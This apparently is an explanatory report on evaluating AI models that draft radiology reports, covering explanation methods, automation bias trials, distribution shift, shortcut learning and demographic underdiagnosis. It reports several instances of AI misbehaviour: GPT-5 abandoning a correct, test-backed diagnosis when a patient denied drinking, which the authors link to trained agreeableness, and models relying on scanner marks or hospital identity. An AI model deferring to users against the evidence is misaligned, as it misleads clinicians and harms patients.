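Suppose, for illustration, that covering the marked region removes the pneumonia finding in 70 of 100 drafts, and covering an equal area elsewhere in the lungs removes it in 65. The small difference gives little evidence that the model relied on the marked region in particular.

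The hospital has to ask the vendor for the results of tests that need the model's parameters, such as randomising them to see whether a heat map changes. The results should come from the version the hospital would use, with the referral note and old records included, because a heat map method that passed on an image-only classifier has not been tested on this product.

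## Testing whether explanations help clinicians catch errors

An explanation can accurately show what a model relied on and still not help a clinician catch its error. Suppose the hospital's model reports pneumonia because of a portable scanner's marks, and its heat map correctly highlights the corner of the film containing them. A radiologist who knows about shortcuts would reject the finding, but a busy one might take the highlighting for a software quirk and sign the draft. To find out whether explanations help, researchers need to give radiologists drafts with known errors and count how many they sign.

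Signing such a draft would be an example of automation bias. Roy, Rashid and Mia (2026), in *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings*, cite a long-standing distinction between commission errors, in which a clinician gives up a correct judgement for wrong advice, and omission errors, in which she misses something because the machine did not flag it. Explanations can do little about omissions because they accompany what the model wrote, and a draft that leaves out a small tumour has no sentence about it to explain. Drafts from UniRG-CXR averaged nearly one clinically significant omission each, so a hospital's test should include drafts with missing findings as well as drafts with false ones.

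### Right and wrong advice, with and without explanations

The basic experiment gives clinicians either correct or deliberately wrong advice, with or without an explanation, which makes four conditions. Accepting wrong advice is over-reliance, and rejecting correct advice is under-reliance. Researchers must report accuracy separately for each condition, because an overall average depends heavily on how many cases with wrong advice they included.

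Suppose, for illustration, that radiologists have to accept or reject a model's answer to one yes-or-no question, whether the film shows pneumonia:

| Illustrative numbers | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted | 80% | 90% |
| Wrong advice accepted | 40% | 50% |

The explanations raised acceptance by 10 points in both rows. The radiologists trust the model more but are no better at telling its good answers from its bad ones. If e is the share of the model's answers that are wrong, then:

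change in accuracy = 10 × (1 − e) − 10 × e = 10 × (1 − 2e) percentage points

At an error rate of 10%, accuracy rises from 78% to 86%. At an error rate of 50%, accuracy does not change, and at higher error rates it falls.

No hospital would buy a model that is wrong half the time, so this looks like a good case for explanations. But the sum counts every mistake as equally harmful. If accepting a wrong answer does k times as much harm as rejecting a right one, the gain turns into a loss at a lower error rate:

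e = 1 ÷ (1 + k)

With k = 4, this is 20%. In the earlier illustration, the model gets 4% of reports wrong for typical patients and 50% wrong for patients who have had a lung removed, so the same persuasive explanations would benefit the typical patients and harm the others. The hospital could get the same gain without explanations by telling radiologists to accept the model's answers more readily. An explanation helps radiologists judge the advice only if it widens the gap between the two rows.

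Some published tests cannot detect this problem. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* acknowledges that its clinicians saw only correct advice, so an explanation could succeed just by being persuasive. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* describes a useful extra control, in which the researchers kept the model's dose in ten cases but randomly shuffled the reasons for it, without telling the doctors. If doctors do equally well with shuffled reasons, they are responding to the presence of an explanation and not to its content.

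### Heat maps from a biased model

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) reports an early large experiment of this kind, with 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. Each saw up to nine vignettes (short written cases) of patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, test results and chest X-rays. The clinicians judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease had caused the failure.

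Clinicians' baseline accuracy, measured on two vignettes without AI input, was 73.0%. Six other vignettes came with AI predictions, three from a standard model and three from a deliberately biased one. Some clinicians, chosen at random, also saw heat maps with the predictions. The table shows the change from baseline in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Model | Prediction only | Prediction and heat map |
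|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

With the biased model, heat maps improved accuracy by 2.3 points, but the interval runs from −2.7 to 7.2, so the true effect could be a small harm or a moderate benefit. Without heat maps, the biased model lowered accuracy by 11.3 points. That is more than the top of the range, so heat maps probably can't offset such a bias. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026), a paper that favours verifying outputs over explaining them, cites the 9.1-point fall with heat maps as evidence against explanations. That is a little unfair, since accuracy fell further without them.

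The heat maps did reveal the bias. One biased model gave patients aged 80 or over a high likelihood of pneumonia, and its heat maps highlighted signs of age such as low bone density, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. Some clinicians diagnosed pneumonia in a patient who didn't have it, even though the heat map clearly marked areas outside the lungs. Healthcare Dive reported that nearly 67% of the participants did not know that a model could be systematically biased. Many of them may therefore not have understood what a strange heat map meant.

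Other experiments with marked images have produced conflicting results. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes 35 neurosurgeons who read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with a prediction and 88.5% when a heat map was added, but the gain from the heat map was not statistically significant. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI advice on x-rays improves interpretation among nonexperts* reports a 2023 experiment by Susanne Gaube and colleagues in which marking the relevant area of an X-ray improved physicians' accuracy. The title of Gaube's paper credits "correct explainable AI advice", which may explain much of the difference, since a persuasive mark helps when the advice is right.

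### Written explanations

Jabbour and colleagues suggested that text might work better than heat maps. Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024) compared the two in *Fool Me Once?*. They recruited 85 doctors and medical students who could read chest X-rays, most of whom were not radiologists. Each participant saw 80 X-rays with suggested findings, 70% of which were correct. Twenty X-rays came with no explanation, 20 with a heat map, 20 with text and 20 with both.

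Across all cases, no display was significantly better than another. But when the suggestion was wrong, participants were 7.3 points less accurate with text alone than with text and a heat map, and 6.2 points less accurate than with a heat map alone. They liked the text best, and thought the model with heat maps was on average 17% less accurate than the one with text, although both were equally accurate.

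An accurate explanation can also support a wrong conclusion. For example, a draft could correctly describe a shadow at the right lung base but wrongly call it pneumonia. Three radiologists rated the factual accuracy of every explanation in the study. When a wrong suggestion came with a comparatively accurate explanation, participants were 10.1% more likely to agree with it than when they saw no explanation.

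Text and a heat map together raised accuracy by 6.3 points over no explanation, but only in cases where the explanation was accurate when the suggestion was correct and inaccurate when it was wrong. Radiologists can't select those cases in advance. The combination also took longer, at 43.1 seconds per film compared with 36.0. Those seven extra seconds were for a single finding, so a draft with five explained findings could use up the half minute that drafts save at Northwestern.

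In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) reached a more favourable conclusion about text explanations. They had 101 American radiologists diagnose 20 published cases each from a short description and at least one scan. Some worked alone, and the rest saw GPT-4's advice in one of three formats. Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning were right 7.2 percentage points more often than those who saw a diagnosis with little or no reasoning. The researchers attribute this to radiologists being better able to spot GPT-4's errors.

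| Format of GPT-4's advice | Cases GPT-4 got right | Followed right diagnosis | Followed wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis with little or no reasoning | 15 of 20 | 81.2% to 90.1% | 25.0% to 30.6% |
| Ranked list of five diagnoses | 13 of 20 | 75.0% to 87.7% | 63.3% to 80.0% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 16 of 20 | 90.8% to 94.0% | 30.4% |

(The ranges reflect whether the accompanying explanation was itself correct. For the list, "right" means that the top diagnosis was right.)

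These figures don't support that account very well. Radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about as often with step-by-step reasoning as with hardly any. They accepted right diagnoses more often with step-by-step reasoning, and that advice was also right slightly more often. When Spitzer and colleagues compared only the cases in which all three formats were right or all were wrong, step-by-step reasoning had no significant advantage (94.0% against 89.6%). They point out that this comparison excludes the cases where the format mattered most, and a separate analysis that adjusted for GPT-4's correctness still favoured step-by-step reasoning. The errors were GPT-4's own, so they were realistic but few, and the 30.4% figure is based on four cases.

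The result for ranked lists is more striking, because they seem to have discouraged doubt when a hospital might expect them to encourage it. Spitzer and colleagues suspect that readers take five named diagnoses for a complete set and stop considering a sixth.

The effect of an explanation also depends on who reads it. *Divergent impacts of explainable AI for dermatological diagnosis* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested lay people on whether moles were cancerous and primary care physicians on a range of skin conditions. The preprint, *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (2025), reports 623 lay participants and 153 physicians. Every kind of explanation made the lay participants more accurate, largely because they deferred to the AI, according to HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis*, a pattern similar to the illustrative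 table above. Explanations written by a language model improved their accuracy most when the AI was right, by about 13%, but also made them trust it when it was wrong. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* adds that the effect was much weaker in people with clinical training but did not disappear. An explanation that is safe for the radiologist may therefore mislead a patient who reads the same draft online.

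### Training and experience

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues, 2025) tested how errors in a chatbot's advice affected 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six vignettes and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half of the physicians got unaltered recommendations, while the other half got recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six vignettes.

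Blinded reviewers scored the physicians' reasoning. The group given advice with planted errors averaged 73.3% and the other group 84.9%, a difference of 14.0 points after adjustment (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Only half of the vignettes contained errors, so the difference on those was probably nearer 28 points, assuming that the errors did not affect the others. Physicians in the group given errors also got their first-choice diagnosis right less often, by 18.3 points. Using the advice was optional, and about 70% chose to use it, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

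The trial did not vary the explanations, so it did not test whether better ones would have helped. It does show that a training course is not enough protection against errors.

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes a mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which experience reduced the harm from wrong AI suggestions but didn't prevent it. The experiment showed 27 radiologists suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. With wrong suggestions, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

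A warning label probably won't help much either. Roy and colleagues cite an experiment by Gaube's group in which inaccurate advice lowered clinicians' accuracy whether it was labelled as coming from an AI or a human expert.

### Other ways to present a draft

Alternatively, the hospital could show the draft only after the radiologist has recorded her own reading. She could then compare the two, and the hospital could see when the draft changed her mind. But advice may help less when it comes late. Spitzer and colleagues cite research in which suggestions from diagnostic software improved accuracy if they came before doctors formed a first hypothesis, but had little effect afterwards. The neurosurgeons, however, read the scans alone first and still gained about five points from the prediction.

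To keep most of the time that drafts save, the hospital could require radiologists to check for only one or two dangerous findings before they see the draft. A radiologist might have to record whether she sees a collapsed lung or a mass, and then edit the rest of the draft as usual.

Another option is to display how much confidence the advice deserves. Qazi's group tested this in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026). They gave 72 physicians trained in AI ChatGPT-5.1's advice on six vignettes, with errors planted in three. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and, for each case, a traffic light and a numerical rating averaged from three other language models. These physicians scored 7.6 points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

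This is better evidence than heat maps have so far produced, but the trial can't separate the effects of the general accuracy figure and the case ratings, because physicians got them together. The score also combines results for sound and flawed advice, so it doesn't show whether a red light made physicians reject good advice, which a hospital would want to know. Planted errors may be unusually easy for other models to detect. If all of the models make the same mistake on an unusual X-ray, the light will be green even though the advice is wrong.

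The software could instead link each sentence to its source. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review, reports that people defer to a machine more as its output becomes harder to check, so checking should be quick. With a link, a radiologist can see within seconds that a sentence came from another patient's file. But a link can also make an outdated finding look well supported, such as pneumonia from last month's report. The hospital should test links with drafts in which the cited passage is genuine but does not support the sentence, and count how many radiologists open the link and how many sign the draft anyway.

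### From vignettes to a working shift

Most randomised studies of diagnostic help from language models have used static written cases or structured tasks, according to *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*. Errors could be easier or harder to catch in real clinical work. A radiologist on duty can phone the referring doctor or look up an older film, which should help her catch errors. But she also has a queue of patients and frequent interruptions. She may also see far fewer errors than the 30% in Kayser's experiment or the half of cases in Qazi's, and so may stop looking for them after weeks of good drafts.

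Evidence from practice is mixed. Roy and colleagues cite a population-scale study by Fenton and colleagues of computer-aided detection, an older technology that marks suspicious areas on mammograms. Radiologists were worse at separating cancers from healthy films with it, scoring 0.871 compared with 0.919 without it, where 1 is perfect. In another study, sensitivity rose by 0.016 among the least skilled readers but fell by 0.145 among the six most skilled. A hospital that reports only a department-wide average could miss such a loss.

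*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial in real clinics, reports a more reassuring result. The researchers looked for signs that physicians had copied the chatbot's assessments into their notes, and could not distinguish these notes from those of physicians who worked without it. But this does not show that the physicians would have caught an error, because they may have paid the chatbot little attention.

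Vignettes are therefore better for comparing displays than for predicting how many errors will reach patients. If radiologists reading the same films catch more planted errors with a traffic light than with a heat map, the hospital has a reason to prefer the traffic light. But the share they catch in a quiet room is probably a poor guide to the share they would catch at the end of a night shift. The hospital can make the test more realistic by using its own radiologists, drafts with real model errors, a normal workload and a much lower share of errors, although with rarer errors it needs many more films.

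## How models behave on patients unlike those in their training data

A vendor's test results measure how well a model performs on patients at the hospitals where the vendor tested it. The hospital considering the X-ray drafting model has different scanners, a different mix of diseases and its own way of writing referral notes, so it needs to know how much of that performance to expect on its own patients. A distribution shift is a difference between the distribution of a model's training data and that of the cases it is used on.

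So far, extrapolation has meant handling an unfamiliar patient with no further training. It can also mean that developers adapt the model to a new disease or instrument, using examples from the new setting. Bommasani and colleagues mostly meant adaptation, since they wanted models that "quickly adapt" to new technologies and settings.

When a model is used on patients unlike those in its training data, most of the hospital's risk comes from failures that nobody notices. At the start of the pandemic, a model trained in 2019 to draft radiology reports would have drafted them for X-rays of patients with COVID-19, probably mentioning pneumonia, because such a model normally writes something about any film. Failures in those first weeks might have gone unnoticed because the drafts would have read like any others. Months later, its developers could have fine-tuned the model on confirmed cases and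 tested it again, and those tests would have shown if the adaptation had failed.

### Three things that can change

Let x stand for everything the model receives about a patient and y for the truth, such as whether the patient has pneumonia. The training data contain the two in certain proportions, which can be split up in either of two ways:

P(x, y) = P(x) × P(y|x) = P(y) × P(x|y)

The distribution of inputs, P(x), changes when a hospital buys a new scanner. Missaoui, Saadaoui and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning for Radiomics in Oncology*, list settings that alter measurements taken from a scan without any change in the tumour, including CT tube voltage, slice thickness and MRI magnet strength. Measurements of brightness and texture vary most, while those of shape are usually more stable. In pathology, *A Distributional Robustness Margin For Pathology Foundation Models* (2026) shows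 samples of the same tissue classes from several hospitals, and one hospital's are markedly more purple than another's. If only the inputs change, the correct answer for a given image stays the same, but the model may fail simply because it was trained on few similar images.

The frequency of disease, P(y), changes when the model moves from the emergency department to a clinic that X-rays people before routine surgery. Pneumonia looks the same on the film, but far fewer patients have it.

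The link between input and disease, P(y|x), changes when the meaning of an input changes. Suppose that doctors at the training hospital wrote "query pneumonia" on a referral only after hearing crackles in the chest, while the new hospital's ordering software inserts the phrase for every patient with a cough. A model that learned to associate the phrase with pneumonia will now report pneumonia too often. This kind of change is the hardest to spot because each note looks ordinary.

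These categories overlap because a change in disease frequency also changes P(y|x). For example, a positive result is less likely to be correct in a healthier population. The last category is therefore best reserved for changes that frequency alone can't explain. Moving a model to a new hospital usually brings all three kinds of change at once.

### The same model at 20% and at 2%

As the earlier comparison of these two settings showed, a draft that reports pneumonia is less likely to be correct where pneumonia is rarer. Suppose that 20% of the training patients and 2% of the clinic's patients had pneumonia, and that the model's sensitivity and specificity were both 90% in each setting.

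| Illustrative numbers, per 1,000 patients | Prevalence 20% | Prevalence 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with pneumonia | 200 | 20 |
| Correct reports of pneumonia | 180 | 18 |
| False reports of pneumonia | 80 | 98 |
| Missed cases | 20 | 2 |
| Positive predictive value | 180 ÷ 260 = 69% | 18 ÷ 116 = 16% |

A positive draft multiplies the odds of pneumonia by 9 (90% ÷ 10%) in either place. The odds rise from 1:4 to 9:4 where prevalence is 20%, but only from 1:49 to 9:49 where it is 2%.

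If a model gives a probability, the hospital can correct it without retraining anything:

new odds = old odds × (odds of disease here ÷ odds of disease in the training data)

A stated 69% probability of pneumonia at 20% prevalence corresponds to odds of 9/4. At 2% prevalence, the odds become 9/4 × (1/49 ÷ 1/4) = 9/49, a probability of 16%. The drafting model writes "in keeping with pneumonia" in both settings and gives no probability, so the radiologist has to remember that a patient described this way is much less likely to have pneumonia where prevalence is lower.

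The correction also assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay the same. They may not, because people who feel well enough for routine surgery are likely to have milder pneumonia that shows up more faintly. If sensitivity fell to 70% in the clinic, the model would miss six of the 20 cases instead of two, and the positive predictive value would drop to about 13%.

### Why a good test score may not carry over

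Developers often test a model on patients held back from its training dataset. Those patients had the same hospital, scanners and doctors as the training patients, so a shortcut that works in training also works in the test.

Suppose that, at the hospital that supplied a model's training data, 80% of patients with pneumonia were X-rayed with a portable scanner, compared with 20% of those without pneumonia. A model that ignored the lungs and reported pneumonia on all portable X-rays and no others would have a sensitivity and a specificity of 80% there. At a hospital that used portable scanners for half of its patients, whether or not they had pneumonia, both figures would fall to 50%, which is no better than chance.

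Shortcuts of this kind occur in real data. Bommasani and colleagues mention that diagnostic models have relied on surgical markings. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) describes another shortcut in The Cancer Genome Atlas, a public collection of tissue slides from more than 140 institutions. Each site code stands for one institution and one type of cancer, so any trace of the site in an image can reveal the diagnosis.

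A model that relies on the lungs and one that relies on marks left by the scanner could get the same test score. Researchers call this underspecification, meaning that several rules fit the data equally well and the data don't determine which one the model learns. A higher score on the same kind of test doesn't show which rule it learned. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* cites an experiment in which different devices scanned identical slides. The models' ability to rank cases stayed largely stable, but the match between their predicted probabilities and the outcomes varied with the scanner. A patient close to a treatment threshold could end up on either side of it depending on the scanner. Neither the size of a model nor the scale of its pretraining reliably predicted whether it would avoid this variation.

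A theorem by Ben-David and colleagues (2010), which the Stanford report cites, sets out what it would take for a test score to carry over. For a model that gives yes-or-no answers:

error at the new hospital ≤ error at the old hospital + ½d + λ

The vendor's test measures the error at the old hospital. The distance d measures how much the two groups of patients differ, based on how often models of this type disagree with each other. Any two such models disagree at some rate at each hospital, and ½d is the largest difference between those two rates over all possible pairs. The last term, λ, is the lowest sum of error rates at the two hospitals that any single model of this type can achieve. It is large when the same input has different correct answers at the two hospitals, because no single model can then be right at both.

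The proof compares the vendor's model with that best shared model:

1. At the new hospital, the vendor's model can be wrong only where it disagrees with the shared model or where the shared model is wrong too.
2. The two models disagree at most ½d more often at the new hospital than at the old one.
3. At the old hospital, they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong.

The formula adds these terms together. With an old error of 5%, a ½d of 10% and a λ of 4% (illustrative again), the new error is at most 19%. It could be much lower, since the theorem gives only an upper limit. A vendor's score supplies only the 5%. The hospital can estimate d from films without diagnoses, but to estimate λ it needs films from its own patients with confirmed diagnoses. The formula can be applied to each yes-or-no finding in a drafted report, but not to the report as a whole, which can be wrong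 in many ways at once and so has no single error rate.

### Does broad pretraining solve the problem?

A foundation model learns from far more varied data than older medical models did, so fewer patients should be unlike those in its training data. Bommasani and colleagues also report a hypothesis that pretraining makes a model represent different populations more similarly.

The Stanford group's best example comes from ordinary photographs. CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained on images with captions, and a standard image classifier both scored 76% on ImageNet, a well-known object-recognition test. On sketches of the same kinds of object, CLIP scored 35 points higher than the classifier. But the group did not expect pretraining to stop models from relying on shortcuts, and noted that pretraining on ImageNet had helped large models little on medical images.

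Evidence from medicine is also encouraging. Jang and Lee (2025), in *AI-Driven Digital Pathology*, describe CHIEF, a pathology model pretrained on 60,530 slides from 19 parts of the body. It beat models built for a single task by up to 36.1% on 32 independent sets of slides from 24 hospitals. But it could beat those models without working equally well everywhere. *Domain-generalizable oral cancer classification* cites an independent comparison of pathology models in which performance still varied appreciably from site to site.

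#### Models that recognise the hospital

Pathology offers an unusually direct way to test the hypothesis about d. de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, took 2,000 small patches of tissue from five types of cancer and five centres. Ten foundation models turned each patch into a vector. The researchers then found each patch's 50 nearest neighbours, meaning the patches with the most similar vectors, and calculated:

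robustness index = neighbours with the same cancer type ÷ neighbours from the same centre

If 30 of the 50 neighbours shared the cancer type and 40 shared the centre, the index would be 0.75. Of the ten models, only Virchow2 scored above 1, at 1.2. Phikon-v2 scored 0.74, lower than the version it replaced.

The researchers also trained a simple classifier on the vectors to predict either the cancer type or the centre. These are its accuracies for five of the models:

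| Model | Cancer type | Medical centre |
|---|---|---|
| Phikon-v2 | 83.0% | 99.3% |
| Virchow2 | 78.6% | 95.7% |
| H-optimus-0 | 76.7% | 94.8% |
| UNI2-h | 75.4% | 96.0% |
| Prov-GigaPath | 71.1% | 93.4% |

All five represent the source of the tissue more clearly than the cancer in it. (Some patches may contain too little information to identify the cancer, which lowers the middle column.)

A model could encode where a slide came from without using that information in a diagnosis, so De Jong and colleagues examined the errors of a classifier that assigns each patch the most common cancer type among its neighbours. When it chose the wrong cancer, the neighbours that caused the error came from the patch's own centre more often than the one time in five expected by chance. For Phikon-v2, the closest of these neighbours came from the same centre in more than 95% of cases. The simple classifier,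 which can learn to disregard parts of the vector, tended to fail on the same patches. The centre therefore appears to affect the predictions, although the overlap between the two classifiers' errors is only a correlation.

*Towards robust foundation models for digital pathology* (Kömen, de Jong and colleagues, 2026) extended the work to 20 models and found weaknesses in all of them that could cause major diagnostic errors. It used a different index, which runs from 0 to 1. The index counts only neighbours with the same disease from another centre and neighbours with another disease from the same centre, and gives the share that have the same disease. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) reports that scores in the preprint ranged from 0.463 to 0.877, and that models with more training data tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.692). Correcting the colours of the slides, adjusting the vectors afterwards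 and training models to match images with text each reduced the errors but didn't eliminate them. The last of these is closer to how developers build a drafting model.

#### Teaching a model to ignore the scanner

*Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* presents a more ambitious fix, which fine-tunes a model on images of the same tissue prepared with 13 staining recipes and scanned on seven machines. Training makes the model's vectors for the same spot more similar across these conditions and its vectors for different spots less similar. The different spots used for comparison all come from the same scanner and stain, so the model can't use either to identify the match.

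Seven pathology models scored between 0.470 and 0.861 on the 0-to-1 robustness index before fine-tuning and between 0.836 and 0.909 after it. They also got better at matching tissue across scanners and stains left out of the fine-tuning, and at classifying slides in a separate collection. The gain on the index is somewhat inflated, because the researchers used the same index to choose which version of each model to keep. Calibration, the agreement between predicted probabilities and actual results, got worse in several models. A hospital that relied on those probabilities could therefore be worse off with a model that looked more robust.

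The method would be difficult to use for chest X-rays. A laboratory can scan the same glass slide on many machines, but X-raying a patient on seven machines would mean seven doses of radiation. Developers would have to use phantoms (dummies that imitate the body), simulate the differences between machines, or use different patients, in which case they couldn't be sure that only the machine had changed.

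### Gaps between groups of patients

A model can also perform unevenly within one hospital. In *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested CheXzero, which learned from chest X-rays and their reports without separate diagnostic labels. They looked mainly at underdiagnosis, in which a model classifies a sick patient as healthy. *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs* had earlier highlighted this error because it can leave a patient untreated. Older classifiers made it more often with Black patients, and some researchers hoped that a model trained without human labels would inherit less of the bias.

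On 666 X-rays from Stanford, CheXzero detected three findings about as well as three radiologists, or better. It ranked an X-ray with a given finding above one without it 92% to 94% of the time. But the differences in missed diagnoses between men and women, old and young patients, and Black and white patients were all larger for the model than for the radiologists.

In the much bigger Boston collection, CheXzero wrongly cleared women, patients aged 18 to 40 and Black patients more often than others, and it wrongly cleared Black women even more often. Among women, the rate differed by about 20 percentage points between those aged 18 to 40 and those over 80. Women supplied 48% of the images in that collection, so a shortage of women's X-rays probably doesn't explain the gap between the sexes.

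CheXzero had a lower false-positive rate in the groups where it missed disease more often. This suggests that part of the problem is using one cut-off for everyone. If young people's X-rays generally get lower disease scores, a cut-off that suits the whole population will clear too many young people and too few old people. A hospital could change the cut-off for a group, but not with a drafting model, because such models don't use one.

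Yang and colleagues then tested CheXzero on 48 findings in X-rays from a Spanish hospital. Its training had included no labelled examples of these findings. The gap in missed diagnoses between men and women exceeded 5 points for 31 of them, and the gap between the youngest adults and the oldest patients exceeded 20 points for 45. The largest age gap, 100 points for breathing tubes in the neck, was based on only 163 cases across all ages, so it may well reflect a handful of patients in one age group.

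A simple classifier could also predict a patient's characteristics from CheXzero's vectors, scoring 0.92 for recognising women, 0.94 for young adults and 0.78 for Black patients, where 0.5 is chance. Radiologists looking at the same X-rays did little better than chance at identifying race. Yang and colleagues think this information may drive the underdiagnosis, but they haven't shown that it does, and a model might need to use age to read some X-rays correctly.

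A hospital should ask for results by sex, age and race, and for the number of sick patients in each group, since a small group gives only a rough estimate.

### Notes in an unfamiliar style

Text can also be unfamiliar to a model. Test questions tend to present symptoms in tidy medical language and the right order, whereas a real referral note may be rambling, emotional or inconsistent. *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy* (Shen, Wu and Yu, 2026) evaluated seven language models on clean and altered versions of written cases. The alterations included irrelevant detail, everyday language, jumbled dates, distress, and a patient who contradicted the test results.

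On the clean cases, the models were almost impossible to tell apart. Five of the seven got 39 of 40 questions about urgency right. They differed widely on the altered cases, as one would expect if the clean test had left their behaviour underspecified. These are the results for the four largest models:

| Model | Correct judgements reversed after a contradiction | Change in information score with emotional wording |
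|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 27.3% | −39.0% |
| Qwen3-Max | 15.0% | −20.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 10.3% | +39.7% |
| DeepSeek | 5.9% | +24.9% |

In one case, GPT-5 diagnosed liver damage from alcohol, which the blood tests clearly indicated, but dropped the diagnosis when the patient firmly denied drinking. Shen and colleagues suspect that training a chatbot to be agreeable makes it too likely to accept what people tell it, but they did not test this.

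The contradiction results are based on small numbers. GPT-5 reversed nine of its 33 correct judgements and DeepSeek reversed two of 34. Chance alone would produce a difference this large about 4% of the time. Clinicians at a single institution wrote the cases, and a language model graded the answers.

The results for emotional wording are harder to trust. The published formula for the information score multiplies the share of relevant facts a model finds by the share of its stated facts that are right, then divides by the logarithm of the reply's length. That score could not exceed 1 for any reply of nine tokens or more, yet the reported scores go above 6, so the formula must be missing a step. The direction of the changes may still be right. Emotional wording hurt some models and helped others, which is a good reason to test the particular model being considered.

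A low rate of reversals isn't always a good sign. A heavily compressed version of Qwen reversed only 5.3% of its correct judgements, but it also extracted very little information from the altered notes, so a contradiction in a note was unlikely to change its judgement.

The study did not include images, so it provides no direct evidence about a model that drafts X-ray reports. The hospital could run a similar test by rewriting the notes for 50 old cases in the style of its busiest emergency doctors, without changing the facts, and checking whether any findings in the draft reports change.

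### What fine-tuning on local data can recover

A vendor may offer to fine-tune the model on the hospital's own records. Whether this is worth doing depends on what has changed:

| What differs at the new hospital | Possible repair | What the hospital has to supply |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency of disease | Adjust the probabilities or the cut-off | The local frequency |
| Appearance of the images | Fine-tune on images from its own machines | Films, with or without diagnoses |
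| Meaning of an input | Fine-tune on confirmed cases, or remove the input | Films and notes with reliable diagnoses |

The pathology experiment is good evidence that the second repair works, since fine-tuning without diagnostic labels made every model less sensitive to stains and scanners. Bommasani and colleagues also report that continuing pretraining on specialised material significantly improved performance on some kinds of data, such as satellite images and specialised texts.

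Fine-tuning can damage abilities that nobody thinks to retest. Shen and colleagues compared an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model with a version fine-tuned on medical text. When the patient contradicted the evidence, the medical version reversed 50.0% of its correct judgements, compared with 27.3% for the original. It also gave inconsistent answers in 13 of 40 pairs of cases that differed only in the patient's sex, age or place of residence, while the original did so in six. The study tested only one small model and one set of medical texts, so other fine-tuning may not cause the same harm. Still, the result is a reason to repeat all the tests after fine-tuning, not just the one it was meant to improve.

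Fine-tuning on a hospital's own records can also teach a model shortcuts that work only at that hospital. If the hospital uses its portable scanner mostly for very sick patients, the model will learn to associate portable films with illness. It will do well there until the hospital changes how it uses the scanner. Testing on more patients from the same hospital would not expose the shortcut, but testing on patients from a second hospital that uses portable scanners differently would.

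Fine-tuning also helps patients with rare conditions least, although they need it most. In an illustrative set of 10,000 local films, a condition that affects one patient in ten provides 1,000 examples, while one that affects two in a thousand provides 20. Average performance will improve because of the common condition, but performance on the rare one may hardly improve.

### When nobody outside the company knows what a model has seen

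A hospital can't tell whether a patient is unlike those in the training data without knowing who was in it, and developers often don't disclose this. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* reports that most leading pathology models were trained on private slides from a single institution or a few health systems. A table in *Artificial intelligence in digital pathology diagnosis and analysis* lists 1.5 million slides for Virchow, all from one cancer centre in New York. A hospital can infer little from that number about how the model will handle slides from a small laboratory that uses a different stain.

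Secrecy about training data also makes test results hard to interpret. External validation means testing a model on patients from outside its training data. A test on the Boston X-ray collection isn't external for a product built on MedGemma, which learned from that collection. A vendor might still describe the test as external, and may not realise the mistake if the company that sold it the underlying model doesn't disclose its data.

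The hospital should ask which hospitals, countries, years and types of scanner supplied the training data for each stage of development. If it gets no answer, it can at least test the model on films taken after the developer finalised it, since those cannot have been in the training data. Shen and colleagues took a similar precaution by having clinicians write all their cases from scratch. Recent films rule out memorised answers, but they don't show which patients are unlike those in the training data. If the model fails on one of these films, the hospital won't know whether the patient was unusual or the model was simply poor.

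## Detecting unfamiliar cases and returning them to a clinician

A hospital that can't find out who was in the training data can still try to detect unfamiliar cases as they arrive. The model, or separate monitoring software, scores how unfamiliar or uncertain each case is. If the score is above a threshold, the system withholds its draft, which researchers call abstention, and a radiologist reads the film from scratch.

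A test of Harrison.Rad 1.5, a model that drafts X-ray reports, shows why a hospital would want unfamiliar cases detected and returned to a clinician. When its developer gave it an artificial X-ray containing an apple-shaped object, the model labelled the object a prosthesis, which *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes as the closest concept it had learned.

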